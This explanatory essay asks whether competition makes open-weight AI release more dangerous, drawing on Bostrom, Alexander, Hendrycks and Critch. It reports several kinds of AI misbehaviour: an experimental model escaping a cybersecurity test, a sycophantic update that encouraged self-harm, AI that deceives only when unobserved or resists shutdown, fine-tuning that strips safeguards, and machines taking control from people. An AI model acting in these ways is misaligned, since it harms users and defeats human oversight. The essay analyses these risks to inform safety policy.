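# Does competition between organisations make the open release of powerful AI more dangerous?

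## What open release means and where competition enters

A trained AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights, which hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model and alter it. The companies at the frontier, which make the most capable models at a given time, mostly keep this file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Other companies post it on the internet for anyone to download. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how far this open release should go. Much of the disagreement concerns competition, specifically what rival developers, users and machines will do to one another once anyone can download a powerful model.

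### Closed models, open weights and what people do with them

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor its use, change it or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, divides the range from closed to open into seven steps. At one end, a company lets no outsider use the model. The next steps are chat applications, connections through which other software can send requests, and services that let customers retrain a model without receiving its weights. At the other end, the developer releases the weights, training data and code without conditions. The middle step, where the developer releases the weights, matters most for the argument about competition.

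Open release now means publishing a model's weights. In the debate before about 2020, it also meant publishing the methods and code needed to build a model, which helps rivals more. Journalists and companies often call today's releases "open source", which overstates how open they are. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the description of the training data that the official open-source definition requires.

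Most releases come with a licence. Lambert (2026) compared the terms in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lets people use, change and sell its models more or less freely, while the licence of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to it and earn more than $20 million. Courts have tested few of these conditions. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that they restrain anyone determined to ignore them, and point to allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although Meta's licence forbade it.

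Fine-tuning helps explain why a published model spreads so far from its maker. It means training an existing model further to change its behaviour or specialise it, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch. It can turn a general model into one that drafts legal contracts or speaks a minority language. It can also remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Companies build on fine-tuning too. According to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, 2026), reporting a survey by the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, most of the very large open models that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that they had fine-tuned, compressed or converted.

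Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability cheaply. The copier needs only the outputs, so the technique also works on closed models, and keeping the weights private slows imitation but doesn't stop it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the leading closed laboratories sell distillation rights to American makers of open models.

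### What changes at release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since been downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had turned out to have the same fault, OpenAI could have released a better version, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

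Hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still run it and share it. Fixing a released model is no easier than recalling it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer cannot guarantee that anyone will install an update, and that companies that have built products on the model inherit its flaws.

The developer of an open model also can't see how people use it. The seller of a closed model can check who its customers are, look for misuse and cut off an account. It usually also adds filters that block harmful requests and answers. A developer can ship such filters with open weights, but anyone running a private copy can switch them off. Safeguards trained into the weights are harder to remove, though as Casper and colleagues write, enough fine-tuning undoes them in any model, and people have already made thousands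 of variants of open text models for that purpose. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withhold the model. A cautious developer can learn something before that point by first offering the model as a service. Mistral, a French company, released its Large 4 model as a public preview in October 2026, trained it for three more weeks, and published the weights at the end of the month.

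Users gain what the developer loses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists distributed power, fewer single points of failure and easier safety research among the benefits of open weights. Hall gives an example in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with commercial American models, but safety restrictions stopped those models from analysing some of the malicious code, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model.

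### Three kinds of competition

Arguments about open release often slide between three rivalries that work differently.

Developers compete to build better models sooner. People worry that a hurried company will skip steps such as testing a model thoroughly or holding it back until the tests are done. Much depends on a developer's lead, meaning how far it is ahead of the next developer in capability or in months.

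Firms and states that use AI also compete, and most of them never train a model. Suppose a bank lets a model approve loans without a clerk reading the files, and undercuts its rivals. Its rivals may then drop their own clerks, even if they think the clerks catch real errors. Armies face a similar temptation when an adversary lets machines decide faster than officers can. A developer selling a closed model could forbid such a use or require a human check. With open weights, the user makes that decision while under pressure from rivals.

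Competition can also arise between the AI systems themselves. AI agents already trade, negotiate and write software with little supervision, and they interact with other agents doing the same. In stock market flash crashes, an early example of this, trading algorithms reacting to one another moved prices faster than people could step in. Selection is a slower process, in which variants that are copied more often come to make up more of a population. Open weights supply both the variants and the copying. According to Wallstreetcn, Hugging Face hosted 2.96 million public model repositories in mid-2026. About 86% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Copying is therefore very uneven, but people chose which models to download, and download counts don't measure whether the popular models are harmful.

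Open release may create a multipolar world if it puts strong models into enough hands. In such a world, many independent actors hold comparable power and none can impose rules on the rest. Some people find this reassuring and others find it alarming, often because they are thinking of different rivalries.

### Why rivals may do what none of them wants

The economics of the race between developers has been worked out in the most detail. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, describes the race as a collective-action problem in which all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. The paper defines cooperating as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defecting as falling below that level. Companies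 that cooperate in this sense still compete over everything else.

An invented case shows the structure. Two firms race to build the same system, and the market is worth 100 to whichever finishes first. If they take equal care, each has an even chance. If only one of them cuts its safety work, it saves time and wins nine times in ten. A winner that took care does no damage. A winner that cut corners causes accidents, and the lost trust and harsh new laws that follow cost both firms 30 each. Their average results are:

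| | Firm B keeps up safety work | Firm B cuts safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps up safety work | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets −17, B gets 63 |
| Firm A cuts safety work | A gets 63, B gets −17 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

The 63 is nine-tenths of 100 minus nine-tenths of 30. Firm A does better by cutting safety work whatever B does. If B doesn't cut, A gets 63 instead of 50, and if B does, A gets 20 instead of −17. The same is true for B, so both cut. Each has the same even chance as before, but ends up with 20 instead of the 50 it would have had if neither had cut. This is a race to the bottom on safety, in which each competitor cuts safety work to keep up, though all would prefer that none did.

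The trap depends on the numbers. If a firm that cuts corners beats a careful rival only six times in ten, it gets 42, less than the 50 it would get by taking care, and care becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does. If each firm loses 50 from the accident instead of 30, the outcome depends on trust, because each firm does best by taking care if it expects the other to, and by cutting corners if it does not. Askell and colleagues list trust, a small advantage from defecting and large shared losses among the conditions that make cooperation more likely.

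They also acknowledge that their analysis assumes coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, and that latecomers do better in many industries. Drug companies race to market too, without a general collapse in safety. They favour the explanation that regulation, liability and customers penalise drug companies for their failures. Some collective-action problems among companies even benefit everyone else, as when a price war lowers prices for buyers. The table leaves out people who neither make nor buy the product but would be hurt by an accident. For them, a low level of safety could be worse than the firms' own losses suggest.

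### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether open release intensifies competition depends on which numbers in the table a free model changes. If customers can get something nearly as good for free, the prize of 100 shrinks and firms have less reason to race. If a trailing firm can start from published weights, the race gets closer, and a few weeks saved on testing may decide it. Both effects are plausible, and they work in opposite directions.

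Competition among users may make a given release more harmful. When users are under little pressure, most may leave the model's safeguards in place and keep a person in charge, but more of them will remove whatever slows them down when they are fighting for market share or territory, and nobody can recall the model once it is released. Someone can consistently believe both that free models make racing unprofitable and that hard-pressed users make each release more dangerous.

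Competition enters at the decision to publish a model. One common test for that decision is marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. A developer can therefore defend a release by pointing to a rival's similar model, and the rival can defend its next release in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that increases in risk that each look acceptable can add up to a substantial one. A single developer can do little to prevent this because, as Özcan and colleagues observe, another company can freely publish the kind of model that the first judged too dangerous to release. But Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in Hall's article that if capable models will spread anyway, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep such abilities from malicious people elsewhere.

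### The position in late 2026

The strongest models are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using an index that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind. Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba (the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Zhipu (GLM) and MiniMax, release most of the capable open models. In the United States, Amazon (2026) published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and Meta, Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI also release weights. OpenAI and Google have published some models but kept their best ones closed. Mistral is the main European developer that releases weights. A few non-profit groups, such as the American institute Ai2, publish their training data and code as well as the weights.

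### Four views and five disputed questions

One view is that open release narrows the gap between developers, which leaves the leader less time to spend on safety. Another is that the danger begins once many people can run powerful systems, because competition then rewards the users and machines with the fewest restraints until people no longer control the outcome. Defenders of openness reply that it weakens the motive to race and keeps any one company, state or machine from dominating the rest. A fourth group holds that the danger comes from the race between closed laboratories at the frontier, and that open models, which come later, add little to it.

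They divide on five questions:

1. Do free models make companies race harder, or do they take away the reward for racing?
2. Does tighter competition actually make developers cut safety work?
3. Does selection among AI systems favour harmful ones?
4. Would many AI systems of similar strength hold one another in check?
5. Do open models take away the time that a cautious leader would need to make its own systems safe?

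## The case that openness tightens the race between developers

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), where he considers the long-run effects of developers sharing their work freely. He uses "openness" mostly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. He focuses on the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and on what he calls the control problem, which is how to design such a system so that it does what its designers intend.

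### From shared methods to a crowded frontier

Some developers are ahead because they know things that others don't. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, the main remaining differences between developers are computing power and data. He therefore expects more developers to be near the frontier.

A footnote in an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom (2016), uses a small model to illustrate how secrecy preserves the gap between rivals, though Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. Suppose an advanced AI requires five key ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one in the time available (the numbers are invented). Working in secret, that researcher has one chance in 100,000 of finding all five. Ten such researchers who pool their ideas have a 65% chance of finding each idea and about a 12% chance of finding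 all five. Now suppose somebody publishes four of the ideas. The lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding the last one, and the group has a 65% chance. The group's advantage has fallen from a factor of nearly 12,000 to 6.5.

In Bostrom's account, a leader with many close rivals loses two options, one of which is pausing. Part of the control mechanism may depend on the details of the finished system, so that nobody can build it in advance. Bostrom supposes that designing, installing and testing this part takes six months after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind a less careful team and perhaps lose any influence over what happens next.

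A close race also stops a developer from accepting a safety measure that makes its system worse. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far enough ahead could accept that speed until researchers found a way to make the system safe with less slowdown, or until the developer had secured a worldwide agreement against launching the unsafe kind. In a close race, the developer would lose to a rival with the faster, unsafe system.

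Both options use up a developer's lead, so the argument depends more on the gap between developers than on how fast the whole field moves. Bostrom thinks openness might also bring advanced AI sooner and leave less time for safety research, but he gives this little weight because he doesn't expect a bit more openness to change the pace much. Economists have since found a related result using formal race models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as finding that fragmenting an industry shifts a fixed pool of its resources toward speed.

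### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander had already made the argument more bluntly in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. OpenAI had launched days earlier as a non-profit that planned to make its work available to everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked its founders whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil, and Sam Altman replied that many AIs, held by many people, would stop the occasional bad actor.

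Alexander thought the danger to worry about was a careless developer rather than a malicious "Dr. Evil", since anyone who could control a superintelligence would already have solved the hardest problem. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral would win a fair race. People had hoped that Dr. Good would have an advantage because the best researchers would understand the stakes and join the safer team. Openness removes that advantage, because if Dr. Good's team publishes the principles it has worked out but delays building the full system until it has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can use those principles to build the system first. Alexander warned that this risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed" of research.

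Bostrom's careless rival has to be good enough to overtake the leader, whereas Alexander's Dr. Amoral hardly needs to do any research, because he starts from Dr. Good's work and skips the last step. That makes Alexander's version more frightening, but it also depends on more assumptions. The published plans have to contain nearly everything that matters. Alexander also assumes that control is difficult and that there will be a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to superhuman ability too quickly for anyone to respond. He grants that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness helps by stopping a sole owner of AI from gathering too much power.

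The essay ends less confidently than it begins. People in the field had given Alexander the impression that several Dr. Amorals were already moving faster than any careful team could match. He wondered whether OpenAI's openness was a desperate gamble that help from academics and open-source programmers might put a Dr. Good in front.

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the argument to real companies. It argued that DeepMind, the London laboratory, once had a comfortable enough lead to take its time if it thought it was close to something dangerous. Then OpenAI became a credible competitor, and its publications helped others compete too. The post does not separate two effects. A rich new laboratory tightens the race even if it publishes nothing, so only the help its publications give to others counts against openness. The writer also thought it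 more likely that neither company was working on anything that led to superintelligence, in which case sharing the research was better than hoarding it.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described disagreement over this argument both within and outside the AI safety community, with many people afraid of a few organisations holding all the power to build advanced AI.

### The reply inside OpenAI

Alexander's essay soon reached OpenAI's founders. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent emailed Elon Musk a link to it, warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the thread, with the correspondent's name blacked out.

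Sutskever, one of OpenAI's leading scientists, answered within the hour and did not dispute the argument. He wrote that if there is a hard takeoff, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that the company did not have to share the science, and Musk replied "Yup."

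After Musk sued the company, OpenAI (2024) quoted the second half of this email as evidence that he had never expected it to give away its most advanced systems. The thread is good evidence that people at a laboratory committed to openness took the argument seriously in private, but weaker evidence that the argument explains what OpenAI did later, because the company also came to see releases as a competitive tool. Willison (2026) quotes a later email in which Altman proposed publishing a model about as capable as GPT-3, partly to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it harder for new efforts to get funding. If that worked, an open release would reduce the number of competing developers. Asked about publishing weights on 31 January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not everyone at the company agreed (recorded by Willison).

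### The arithmetic of the careless competitor

Bostrom writes that if the pool of capable competitors is large enough, it will probably contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. He gives no numbers, but if each of *n* teams independently has a probability *p* of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose *p*, each team's chance of carelessly going ahead, is 5%. The chance that at least one team goes ahead is about 14% with 3 teams, 40% with 10 and 79% with 30. To bring the risk with 30 teams back down to 14%, *p* would have to fall to about 0.5%.

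A team does not have to be amoral to go ahead with an unsafe system. If every team honestly tries to judge whether its system is safe, and their judgements vary, the most optimistic team will be the one that acts, and it may be wrong. Bostrom and two colleagues have called this problem the unilateralist's curse.

The formula assumes that the teams decide independently, but real teams read the same research and answer to some of the same governments. Suppose the safety problem is equally likely to end up looking serious or trivial, and each team has a 1% chance of going ahead if it looks serious and a 9% chance if it looks trivial. Each team's average chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 30 teams goes ahead falls from 79% to 60%. If all the teams always made the same decision, that chance would be 5% however many teams there were.

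Teams also respond to what their rivals do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants chose between safe and unsafe development based partly on their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Imitation can't produce the first careless team, but it can lead others to follow that team. The tendency to take risks when behind is a bigger problem for the formula, because a crowded race has more teams that are behind, so *p* may rise along with *n*.

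Equal capability matters even more. A team two years behind can't take advantage of a six-month pause, so the estimate should count only teams that could overtake the leader while it pauses. If only 3 of the 30 could do that, 14% is the better estimate. Bostrom's argument therefore requires openness to bring more teams close enough to overtake a paused leader. A longer pause also brings more teams within reach, and it gives each team more occasions to change its mind. If 5% were the chance per month, 3 teams would have 18 occasions between them in six months, and the chance that at least one went ahead would be 60%.

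The formula also treats all teams as equally careful. If the teams that openness brings in care less about safety than the established ones, the chance that some team goes ahead rises faster than the formula predicts, and it reaches 100% if any one team is certain to do so. A disaster also requires that the team succeed in building the system and that the system be dangerous without the missing safeguards. Researchers have no agreed figure for any of these quantities, so the formula supports the direction of Bostrom's claim but not a particular percentage.

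### What Bostrom puts on the other side

Bostrom also gives reasons why openness might make AI safer. Outsiders who can examine a system can help make it safer, but they can also help make it more powerful, so this favours openness only if safety work gains more from their help. Bostrom thinks it might, for two reasons. People get less objective feedback on how safe their AI is than on how capable it is, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety, and an outsider may see what they have missed. Safety also benefits everybody, so people with no stake in the company may be relatively keen to work on it. However, an exceptionally altruistic team could lose by letting in less conscientious people, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that most teams will think they are exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are.

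Openness could also weaken the motive to rush. Developers have less reason to put speed before safety if they believe they will share fully in the benefits of AI even when somebody else builds it first. In the invented two-firm race from the previous section, the winner took the whole market of 100 and both firms cut safety work. Suppose instead that the winner must split the 100 equally. If its rival takes care, a firm now gets 50 by taking care too, but only 23 by cutting corners, because it gains nothing by winning and still bears its share of the likely accident. If its rival cuts corners, the firm gets 23 by taking care and 20 by cutting corners. Each firm therefore does better by taking care, whatever its rival does.

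A promise to share the benefits of AI gives rival firms less reason to hurry only if they believe it. Bostrom considers the plan Sutskever favoured, which is to start open and close later. Whatever a project publishes early would probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so early openness may do little to tighten the race when it matters. But a project's openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits if it can close whenever it likes, so rivals who doubt the promise have as much reason to hurry as before.

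His objection also covers only some kinds of openness. He thinks developers should share safety techniques, provided they don't reveal much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance, which may build trust between rivals. In his view, sharing science and code tightens the race, and revealing capabilities may do so too.

He calls his conclusions tentative. He expects almost any increase in openness to do good in the near term, but thinks closer competition would hurt efforts to solve the control problem in the long term. He welcomes the lower chance that a small group captures the benefits of AI. However, he doubts that multiple AIs would reliably keep one another in check, and he worries that competing owners would multiply digital workers until each earned only enough to cover its running costs.

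### Which steps carry over to weights

A rival can learn how to build a model from a published method, but it still has to pay for the training. If the weights are published, the rival gets a finished model without paying to train it, but may learn less about how to build the next one.

Sharing methods seems to narrow the gap between the leading developers less than Bostrom's argument requires. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Greater computing power in training explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where some developers needed up to 61 times less computing power than others to reach the same level. Publishing methods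 should therefore help followers catch one another more than it helps them catch the leader. The study leaves out reasoning models, which do much of their computation after training and now dominate the frontier, so the balance between computing power and methods may have changed.

Open weights get round part of this limit, because the developer has already paid for the computing. A company that downloads the best open model reaches its level at once, but doesn't get the computing power to train a better one. This has changed Alexander's mind. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, takes a neutral position. It explains that the old objection assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak, so anyone with an open model would have been a frontier laboratory. Today, he writes, people can use such a model but not improve on it. That is too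 strong if he means it literally, since companies routinely fine-tune open models, but fine-tuning a model is much less than training its successor.

Dr. Good was in the lead and gave it away, but in late 2026 the developers who publish are mostly followers. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) attributes open releases partly to the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic have over everyone else, and doubts that a Chinese laboratory would publish a model that beat theirs. If so, open weights can bring other developers only up to the follower's level, though this could still crowd the race if that level is close enough to the leader's. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 the number of developers releasing open-weight models has grown faster than the number making closed ones, while the gap in performance has shrunk. This fits Bostrom's prediction, though rising investment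 in AI could have produced the same pattern.

How much a release helps rivals also depends on what they could have got without it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists the routes open to a well-funded competitor or a state: stealing the weights, distilling the model, buying access through a middleman, or using a comparable foreign release. In its baseline, a sophisticated adversary finds an adequate substitute for a withheld model after 1.05 years on average, and has a 61% chance of having one within the first year. These figures are assumptions in a model of misuse and defence, not measurements of a race between developers, but the same logic applies to developers. Release saves the most time for those with no other route to the model, who tend to be poor and small. They are also the least able to train a frontier model, so most of the people a release reaches don't belong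 among the *n* teams in the formula.

Bostrom's point about safety measures that reduce performance applies more directly to published models. People can run a published model without the safeguards that slow it down, and they don't have to train anything to do so. If a safety measure reduces the capability of the leader's model by more than its lead over the best open model, the leader's customers can get better performance from the open model for free. Pausing development creates the same risk for the leader, because free models keep improving in the meantime.

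Of the benefits he weighs against a tighter race, outside research carries over well, because researchers can study a model's inner workings much more thoroughly when they have its weights. The promise to share does not, because a company that publishes its second-best model this year has not committed to publishing the one that decides the race.

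## The case that competition among many machines works against people

Bostrom and Alexander worried about who would build the first superhuman AI and how rushed they would be. Other writers see more danger in many organisations using capable AI systems to compete with one another. They expect the systems that help their owners win to spread, and owners to hand them more and more decisions. This could go badly even if nobody is malicious, and in some versions of the argument every machine does what its owner asked.

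### Hendrycks's evolutionary argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may come to dominate AI development. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and people could lose control of their future to them.

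He calls behaviour "selfish" if it increases a system's own spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. His example from nature is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. On this definition, an AI that does a clerk's job well enough to replace the clerk is often behaving selfishly too, even if it only processes invoices. Defining the word this broadly makes his conclusion easier to reach but also less alarming. His claim that specific traits, such as deception, will spread is more alarming.

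Selection needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970. Members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble the earlier ones they derive from (inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention), and some variants must be copied at higher rates than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for better browsers, and Microsoft eventually built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

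He thinks AI systems easily meet all three conditions. Armies, companies and individuals want different things from a model, so they will adapt it in different ways. Even a single user has a reason to run several models, because a varied group usually makes fewer mistakes than one model. Inheritance happens when people copy a model, modify it, train a new one to imitate it, or reuse its design and training data. Rates of copying differ because people adopt cheaper or more accurate systems.

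Hendrycks acknowledges that car designs and musical genres also meet the conditions, and they don't threaten anyone's control of the future. He thinks AI is different because it can act on its own and may eventually not need people. Since the conditions are so easy to meet, he calls the risk "a question of degree". It depends on how strong the competition is, how much the systems vary and how quickly one generation follows another.

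### How harmful traits could spread without anyone intending it

Suppose two companies give the same job to similar AI agents. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it has the option when doing so would help. Hendrycks expects such agents to do better on average, so other companies will copy them. He also expects supervision to weaken. People check an agent's work carefully at first, but checking costs money, so they stop after months without finding a mistake.

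Deception could spread through training. Developers often reward a model for answers that people judge to be correct, so they also reward it for agreeing with those people when they are wrong. Tests can miss deception too. Volkswagen programmed its cars to emit less during official tests than on the road, and an AI that behaved well only during tests would also pass. If people remove every system they catch misbehaving, the remaining systems will include any that misbehave only when unobserved.

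An AI system can resist being switched off without having a survival instinct. If one system is easy to turn off and another runs half of a company's operations, the second will probably stay in use longer. A system with access to bank accounts and control over other systems can also get more done, so its owner has a reason to extend its powers, and rivals have a reason to do the same with theirs.

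These stories are most plausible when the harm falls on someone other than the owner, or when the owner can't see it. A company may profit from an agent that misleads its competitors, but it has good reason to get rid of one that misleads the company itself. Critics add that people choose which AI systems to copy, much as breeders choose dogs. Hendrycks replies that companies under pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, which may not be what they would choose if they could put safety first. He therefore sees little point in distinguishing deliberate selection from natural selection, and regards nearly all commercial AI development as natural selection.

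His historical evidence is that AI has become harder to understand as it has become more capable. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its designers could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and played better, but nobody could fully explain their decisions. Developers gave up transparency for performance, which supports part of his argument but doesn't show that deceptive or power-seeking systems beat honest ones.

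Animals do cooperate. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and worker bees die defending the hive. Hendrycks argues that most of the mechanisms usually used to explain this behaviour would help AI systems cooperate with one another and leave people out. Returning favours makes sense only while the other side has something to offer. Helping relatives favours those who are similar, and AI systems are more like one another than like people. More intelligent systems might discover moral truths, but he doesn't want to rely on those truths being good for people or on the systems acting on them. He is more hopeful about better training incentives, an "artificial conscience" that blocks harmful actions, and institutions that restrain selfish systems.

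### The Price equation and a 5% advantage

Hendrycks supports his claim that selection works outside biology with an equation published by George Price in 1970. It gives the change in a population's average trait from one round of copying to the next:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*wᵢ*, *zᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ* Δ*zᵢ*)

Here *zᵢ* is the amount of the trait that system *i* has, and *z̄* is the average across all systems. Similarly, *wᵢ* is the number of copies that system *i* contributes to the next round, and *w̄* is the average number. We want to know Δ*z̄*, the change in the average trait.

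The first term on the right, the covariance, is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer. It is zero if all the systems have the same amount of the trait or all leave the same number of copies, so it covers two of Lewontin's conditions. The second term covers inheritance. Δ*zᵢ* is the average difference between system *i* and its copies, and E averages these differences over all systems after multiplying each by the system's number of copies. If copying is exact, this term is zero. If copies bear no resemblance to their originals, it cancels the first term and selection has no effect.

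Take a population in which 1% of systems have weak constraints and the rest have strong ones. Give the weak kind *z* = 1 and the strong kind *z* = 0, so that the average trait is simply the share of systems with weak constraints. Suppose each strongly constrained system leaves one copy per round and each weakly constrained one leaves 1.05, and that copying is exact. (The numbers are invented.) The covariance is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0005, so in the first round the share rises by only a twentieth of a percentage point. But the ratio of weakly to strongly constrained systems grows by 5% every round:

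| Rounds of copying | Share with weak constraints |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 200 | 99.4% |

The weakly constrained systems become the majority of this population in round 95, though someone watching the first 50 rounds might reasonably think they were a fringe problem. Reaching that point takes less than two years if there is a round every week, and about 95 years if there is a round every year.

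We can't tell from the arithmetic which kind of system has the advantage. If customers preferred strong constraints by the same margin, the weak kind would dwindle just as steadily. The advantage also has to last for 95 rounds, during which rivals, customers and regulators can respond. If they removed 5% of the weakly constrained copies in every round, each such system would leave 0.9975 copies on average, and their share would slowly fall. If the advantage were 50%, they would have to remove more than a third in every round.

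### What open release adds to selection

Hendrycks wrote about AI in general and did not set out to criticise open weights, so most connections between his argument and open release are inferences.

He expects users to adapt general models to their own needs, and much of the variation in his argument comes from this. We can infer that open release increases that variation, because it allows changes that a closed developer would refuse. But openness may reduce larger differences between models, since, as Bostrom points out, it makes it easier for laboratories to use the same code and algorithms instead of inventing their own. The likely result is many variants of a few basic models. Constraints can differ among variants of the same model, so selection can still act on them.

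Hendrycks comes closest to discussing open release when he covers inheritance. His lecture slides on the argument give running a "downloaded model" as an example of copying, and fine-tuning as an example of modification. Copies of a downloaded model are exact, as are the copies of a closed model that a company runs in its own data centres. Open release changes who can make copies, so a model can keep having descendants for as long as anyone finds it useful.

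The third condition, different rates of copying, holds for closed models too, because customers use some models much more than others. But only the developer of a closed model can cut a harmful model's rate of copying to zero by withdrawing it. Hendrycks similarly warns that once agents are in use and people depend on them, it may be too late to select for good traits. His warning covers AI systems generally, though, and a closed model that runs a hospital's records would also be hard to withdraw. Hosting sites and large customers have partial control over open models, and the 5% example suggests this might still be enough if harmful variants have only a small advantage.

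Hendrycks also describes an optimistic scenario, in which one trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that others don't bother to build their own. The laboratory's intentions then shape nearly every AI in the world. He considers this highly improbable. Open release would make it even less likely, but so would a handful of closed laboratories competing for customers. His argument requires AI to be widely used and competition to be strong. Under those conditions selection would happen even without openness, though openness could make it stronger and harder to stop.

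### Companies that can't afford to keep people in charge

The economic versions of the argument start from the pressure to delegate to machines, and don't require harmful variants to outbreed safe ones. In Hendrycks's military example, commanders who expect a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but certain defeat if only the enemy uses them, may take the risk. Companies face a milder version of this choice whenever a competitor automates something.

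Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells a story in which that pressure ends badly. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning, and software companies use it to build assistants for managers. The assistants can do most of the managers' work, and companies that don't use them fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry. Heavily automated companies in construction, materials and utilities can deal faster with one another than with anyone else. Eventually they form what Critch calls a "production web", which can keep running without outside input.

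People do well at first. The companies sell them cheap goods and give departing workers generous retirement packages, so harm is hard to prove in court. Regulators can no longer follow the transactions. By the time people agree that the companies are working towards something incompatible with human survival, society depends on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies keep using up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

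Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software automates the engineers before the managers. In another, banks and governments try to keep up, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Critch calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it carries on if one participant drops out and doesn't depend on who performs which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and somebody else can take the lead. Fixing or closing one company would therefore not be enough, so he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

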